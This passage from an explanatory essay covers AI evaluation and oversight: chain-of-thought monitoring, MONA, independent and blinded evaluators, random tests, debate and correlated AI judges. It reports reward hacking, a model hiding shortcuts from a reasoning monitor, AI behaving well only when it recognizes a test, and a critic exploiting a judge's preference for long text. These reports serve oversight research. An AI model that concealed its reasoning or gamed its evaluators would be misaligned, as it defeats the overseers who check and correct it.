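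In the loan experiment, a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summaries, but the penalty probably didn't teach the model to hide this information. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty in one experiment and rewarded such mentions, the model still conveyed nationality indirectly. They think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

Many current systems write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers another way to detect bad behavior. If a health assistant wrote that it was leaving out a side effect because physicians prefer reassuring answers, a developer could discover an influence that the physicians had missed. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call monitoring this reasoning a promising but imperfect form of oversight. They warn that it may be fragile and urge developers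 to consider how their decisions affect it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to earn reward without doing the task as intended) to a model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, the model used shortcut-related terms 61% less often, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

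If shortcuts became 26% more common overall, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. A developer who tracked only the words the model used would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run where the training score could not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

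Visible reasoning may become less informative even without a penalty. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers say OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text.

A developer can still use a withheld signal to decide whether to release a system, as Uesato and colleagues suggest for tampering detectors. But repeated use turns the signal into a target. Suppose a check catches a misleading assistant 90% of the time, independently for each version. If a developer tests up to ten misleading versions and releases the first to pass, there is a 65% chance that one will get through (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The check is more useful if the developer investigates the cause of a failure instead of just trying again.

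### What the methods cost

An AI trained with MONA is unlikely to learn strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. Because of this limitation, Farquhar and colleagues recommend better monitoring rather than MONA for current systems. They developed MONA for future systems whose strategies people may be unable to evaluate.

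MONA improved the true result in the programming task because the strategies it gave up were bad. Decoupled approval with policy gradients also came close to the benchmark in REALab. But the tasks in these experiments had a known way to cheat, and the approval was reasonably informative. A health assistant whose physicians often reject correct but surprising advice would lose more performance under these methods.

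Another drawback is the feedback required. The REALab agents took about 100 million steps. A physician who gave one verdict a minute for eight hours a day would need about 570 years to score that many. A practical system would need less feedback than that, and Uesato and colleagues cite approval-based methods that learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. But decoupling also makes each verdict harder to give, because the supervisor has to imagine the consequences of an action the system did not take.

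Counterfactual scoring can leave evaluators with outdated standards. If the assistant correctly teaches a physician that nicotine patches are safer than she thought, the counterfactual standard excludes that lesson, because she would not have learned it without the assistant. The standard can still reflect a clinical trial that she would have read about anyway, so it may not become as outdated as a rubric from March. But the longer the assistant is in use, the harder it is to say what she would have learned without it.

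The methods also conflict with the proposal to judge assistants by how their users are doing weeks later. Follow-up would expose advice that sounded good but didn't work, the kind of error MONA leaves in place. But MONA excludes outcomes from the overseer's approval, because rewarding them can teach a system to manipulate the measurement. An assistant rewarded when a smoker passes a breath test might learn to remind him not to smoke the day before. A physician who judged that reminder in advance would see that it does little to help him quit. She might still approve a persuasive plan that the breath test would have shown to be useless.

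## Choosing, paying and checking independent evaluators

Training methods determine how verdicts become rewards, but the verdicts come from people. Whoever organizes the evaluation of a health assistant decides which physicians take part, who pays them, what they know about the assistant and who checks their work. Evaluators can lack independence in four ways that call for different remedies.

| Independence in | How it can fail | Possible remedy |
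|---|---|---|
| Selection and pay | The developer rehires physicians who grade generously | Random assignment, with payment from a neutral fund |
| Knowledge | A physician knows which company's assistant wrote the answer | Blinding |
| Exposure | Months of reading the assistant's answers have changed her standard | Rotation, or physicians who have never used the assistant |
| Errors | All the physicians share a mistaken belief or consult the same model | Physicians with different backgrounds who judge separately |

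A physician can be independent in one way and not in another. Even if a regulator picks her at random and she has never seen the assistant, she may still share her colleagues' mistaken belief about nicotine patches.

### An experiment with environmental auditors

Strong evidence on how to choose and pay evaluators comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants have to submit a yearly environmental audit, and for years they chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants.

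About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit. Plants under the old system paid an average of 24,000, usually too little for one. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

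Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new system made false reports of compliance 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest firms. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research center behind the project, reports the fall as 28% and says that in 2015 the regulator introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state.

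The old system already had formal safeguards. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for false reports. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor, so firms could still win business by being lenient.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because re-checks are a weak incentive if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to get hired, and random assignment is not enough if the fee doesn't cover the work. They also found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in its own right.

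### What carries over to AI

An AI company that hires the evaluators of its own product is in a similar position to the plants. The conflict of interest is probably weaker during training, when the company needs accurate verdicts to improve the product, than in a test that decides whether it can sell the product. For such a test, a regulator or a group of hospitals could assign physicians at random and pay them from a common fund. Random assignment would also stop an assistant that has learned which physician is lenient from sending every treatment plan to that physician.

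Re-checks carry over less well to physicians' judgments. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places, so their measurements could expose a false reading. A second physician can offer only another opinion, so a bonus for agreeing with her would reward physicians for sharing her mistakes and penalize anyone who noticed them. Re-checks work better for factual claims, such as whether a trial that an assistant cites exists or whether the assistant booked an appointment it says it booked.

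The experiment also changed the behavior of people who could have reported the truth. An auditor who falsified ten readings faced an 89% chance that the colleges would re-check at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and so had good reason to stop. But a physician who sincerely believes an invented statistic isn't concealing the truth. Paying her differently might make her read more carefully, but it would not give her knowledge she lacks.

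### Blinding, rotation and saved answers

Blinding hides an answer's source from the evaluator. It protects against loyalty to a company and against expectations about a system, such as those labelers had when they judged driving clips after watching a crash. It doesn't protect against persuasive content, and it fails if evaluators can recognize the assistant's style. An editor could hide the style by rewriting every answer in a standard format, but this would also remove differences in tone that might matter to a frightened smoker.

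The system should also be unable to tell when evaluators are watching. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and ran in a cleaner mode during them. They also describe a simulation in which researchers checked the reproduction rate of digital organisms in particular episodes, to prevent them from reproducing quickly. The organisms evolved to reproduce quickly in all the other episodes.

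Passing a test is much weaker evidence of alignment if the AI can recognize the test. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned. A misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests without an error, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognize tests and behave well only during them, the chance remains 50%.

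Rotating evaluators limits how long an assistant can benefit from changing one evaluator's standard. Suppose an answer scores 2 points lower but leads the physician to score each of the assistant's later answers 0.5 points higher. If she reviews only four answers before a colleague replaces her, the assistant gains at most 1.5 points from the other three, so it loses at least 0.5 points overall. But rotation, like a short training horizon, doesn't help when an answer persuades her before she scores it. It also replaces physicians just as they become familiar with the assistant's typical mistakes.

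A hospital could test whether using the assistant has changed physicians' standards by comparing regular reviewers with physicians who have never used it. The hospital should assign physicians to the two groups at random and keep one group from using the assistant until the comparison, because physicians who choose to become reviewers may have had different standards from the start.

A hospital can also check its evaluators by mixing saved answers, unmarked, in with new ones and seeing whether verdicts on the saved answers change. Suppose approval of 500 saved answers rises from 70% in January to 76% in June, while approval of the assistant's new answers rises from 70% to 80%. If the new questions are no easier, only about 4 points of the 10-point rise reflect better answers. The saved set has to be large, because verdicts on a single item vary too much. It should also include answers in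 the assistant's current style, to show whether evaluators are coming to favor that style.

### Random tests and what they reveal

A developer who knows what a test contains can prepare for the test and neglect everything else. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze this as a game between an evaluator and a developer, both of whom may be unaware of some tasks that matter to society. They prove that if a fixed, published test leaves out some of these tasks, it can't guarantee that the developer will build the best model for society.

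When an evaluator keeps the test secret and draws its tasks at random, the developer has to prepare for whatever it thinks might come up. An evaluator whose questions cover only smoking and diabetes can get a developer to work on asthma too, as long as the developer believes asthma might be on the test. The developer's best strategy is also the best one for society if its expectations about the test match what matters to society.

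A test with one random task gives a very noisy score. Using *k* tasks divides the variance of the score by about *k*, but it also shows the developer more of what the evaluator tends to ask. Truong and colleagues calculate how much harm this can do if the developer starts out with accurate beliefs about which tasks matter and then updates them after each test. After *t* rounds, the loss to society is at most

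4*B* · *kt* / (*kt* + *N*)

where *N* is the number of possible tasks and *B* is the largest difference between two models' scores on any one task. With 400 possible tasks, a test that reveals 4 per round reaches half of the maximum, 2*B*, after 100 rounds. A test that reveals 32 per round gets there in 13.

The evaluator can counteract the leak by finding and filling gaps in the test, for example after user complaints or accident reports. Truong and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for balancing noise against leakage, under which an evaluator who corrects the test faster can be more open. If there are 400 possible tasks and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, an evaluator who revises 10% of the test each round should use about 3 tasks per round, and one who revises 20% should use about 5.

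The theory was checked in a simulation based on 48 AI systems' answers to a public benchmark, with an evaluator who at first tested only four of eight skills. The loss peaked and then declined with correction, but kept growing without it.

Repeated access to the evaluators creates a similar leak. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI in scientific publishing and concludes that fixed tests can overstate an AI reviewer's reliability once authors can query it and adapt. It cites experiments in which repeated feedback from an evaluator helped manuscripts score higher.

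Random tests hide which tasks come next, but not the weaknesses that all evaluators share, such as overrating a confident tone. Secrecy also makes a test harder for outsiders to audit, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge.

### Waiting for the outcome

Evaluators can also judge an answer later, once its consequences are known. A physician who approved a quit-smoking plan in January might rate it lower in July, after learning that the smoker relapsed within a week. Hindsight helps most with advice that sounds good at the time. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting reply may be reasonable on its own, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation, and an evaluator who rates each reply separately would not penalize that delay.

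Delayed outcomes provide little information per person. Suppose one version of an assistant gets 10% of smokers to quit and another gets 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, a hospital would need to follow about 3,800 smokers per version until it measures the outcome. Even then, it would learn which version did better but not which sentence helped. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem and warn that training tends to drift toward whatever signal is frequent and easy to collect.

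Follow-up results can be distorted when some people don't respond. Suppose 20 of 100 smokers quit, and half of those who quit answer the follow-up, but only a quarter of those still smoking do. The hospital hears from 10 who quit and 20 who didn't, so the success rate appears to be 33%. If the assistant's manner makes people ashamed to report a relapse, and only a tenth of those still smoking answer, the apparent rate rises to 56% although nobody else has quit. An assistant trained on follow-ups could therefore raise its score by influencing who replies.

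Interpreting the outcome also reintroduces human judgment. A smoker who quit because of an invented statistic may never regret the conversation, and a patient who had bad luck with a sensible treatment may regret taking good advice. Physicians who know that a treatment failed may also judge the original advice too harshly.

These problems are less serious if a hospital uses outcomes to check its evaluators rather than to reward the assistant directly. As with the repeated readings in Gujarat, the hospital could follow up a random sample of patients, find out which rubric criteria had predicted quitting, and give those criteria more weight. The assistant would have less reason to manipulate the follow-ups, but it would still have some if the new weights affected its later rewards.

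### Help from another AI

An evaluator who can't check an answer alone could ask an AI for help. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Supporters of debate hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser assigned to argue for an answer that is wrong about half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected judgments from 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about the topic.

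| Study | Help | Correct before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% → 65.3% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, when a single adviser argued for a wrong answer to people who had started out right, only 49.3% of them stayed right.

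The 16-point gain in the later study overstates the benefit of debate. The debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, so its accuracy would probably have risen somewhat anyway. It finished about 9 points above the group with a single adviser. In both studies, one debater always defended the truth, whereas a physician may have to choose between two bad treatment plans. The debaters also had not been trained against these judges, so their arguments had not been selected to exploit the judges' weaknesses.

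Voting worked better than discussion. When Carro and colleagues let groups of people discuss a debate they had read, accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Debate helped AI judges less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The main objection to giving evaluators AI help is that the helper could manipulate them too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where manipulating the judge can raise the helper's reward. One Gemini model played both the solver of mathematics problems and the helper, a critic that argued against the solutions. A weaker Gemini model judged whether each solution was correct. If six of the judge's eight votes favored the solver, the solver received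 a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when it was trained on the correct answers. With a critic, accuracy also held up as training continued, which matters more in fields like medicine, where a developer can't easily tell when to stop training.

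But this worked only because the researchers restricted the critic. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favored long texts. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but also cut short some useful explanations. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training without such limits probably leads to manipulation of the judge by default.

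The objection is therefore correct, but it doesn't rule out AI help. A critic can show the judge what is wrong with a persuasive answer, but it can also mislead the judge in new ways. A medical critic might learn that physicians reject any plan once they read about a rare side effect, and use this to get good plans rejected. Developers can limit length because they already know it can sway judges, but they would have to discover other weaknesses before they could guard against them. Debate may also become less effective as systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison across four games in which debate did best among the methods tested, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

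### Do ten physicians with one model count as ten judges?

Suppose all ten physicians on a panel consult the same AI model before grading. Even if they work in different hospitals and never speak to each other, the model's mistakes can affect all their grades.

Statisticians measure this kind of overlap with an effective number of votes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

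effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Ten judges with uncorrelated errors count as ten votes, and ten who always make the same errors count as one.

AI judges often make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent judges. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli's figures for human annotators were higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

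Other studies found similar overlap. Ten judges counted as 3.51 independent votes in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), and 21 combinations of models and prompts counted as about 2.6 in *SynthAVE* (2026). Using different companies' models helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel also did better than any single judge.

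Suppose ten physicians would make independent errors if they worked alone, but each copies the model's verdict a fraction *q* of the time. If the physicians and the model are equally accurate, the correlation between any two physicians' errors is *q*². The ten physicians then count as 3.1 independent votes if they copy half the time, and as 1.5 if they copy 80% of the time.

Giving each physician a different model might not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three companies' models to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the errors of the physicians' models were that correlated, ten physicians who each copied a different model 80% of the time would count as only 1.8 independent votes.

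The loss is more serious when an optimizer is searching for weaknesses. Suppose each physician, working alone, would accept a wrong answer 30% of the time. The chance that at least six of ten independent physicians accept it is about 5%. But if each physician copies the shared model 80% of the time, the assistant only has to find a wording that the model approves to raise that chance above 99%.

Real experts may copy less than this. Spiro looked for signs that AI models had influenced the crowd forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website, after ChatGPT's release. Forecasts did move toward what the models would predict, but both were moving toward the truth, which explained the shift. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models.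 Physicians who defer to AI suggestions, as many radiologists did in the mammography experiment, may be more easily influenced.

A hospital can preserve some independence by having physicians record a verdict before they consult a model. It can then compare their verdicts from before and after to see how often they follow the model and how often it leads them to accept a wrong answer. Physicians can still repeat errors they learned from the model earlier, even in their unaided verdicts, so the hospital would also need some evaluators who rarely use one.
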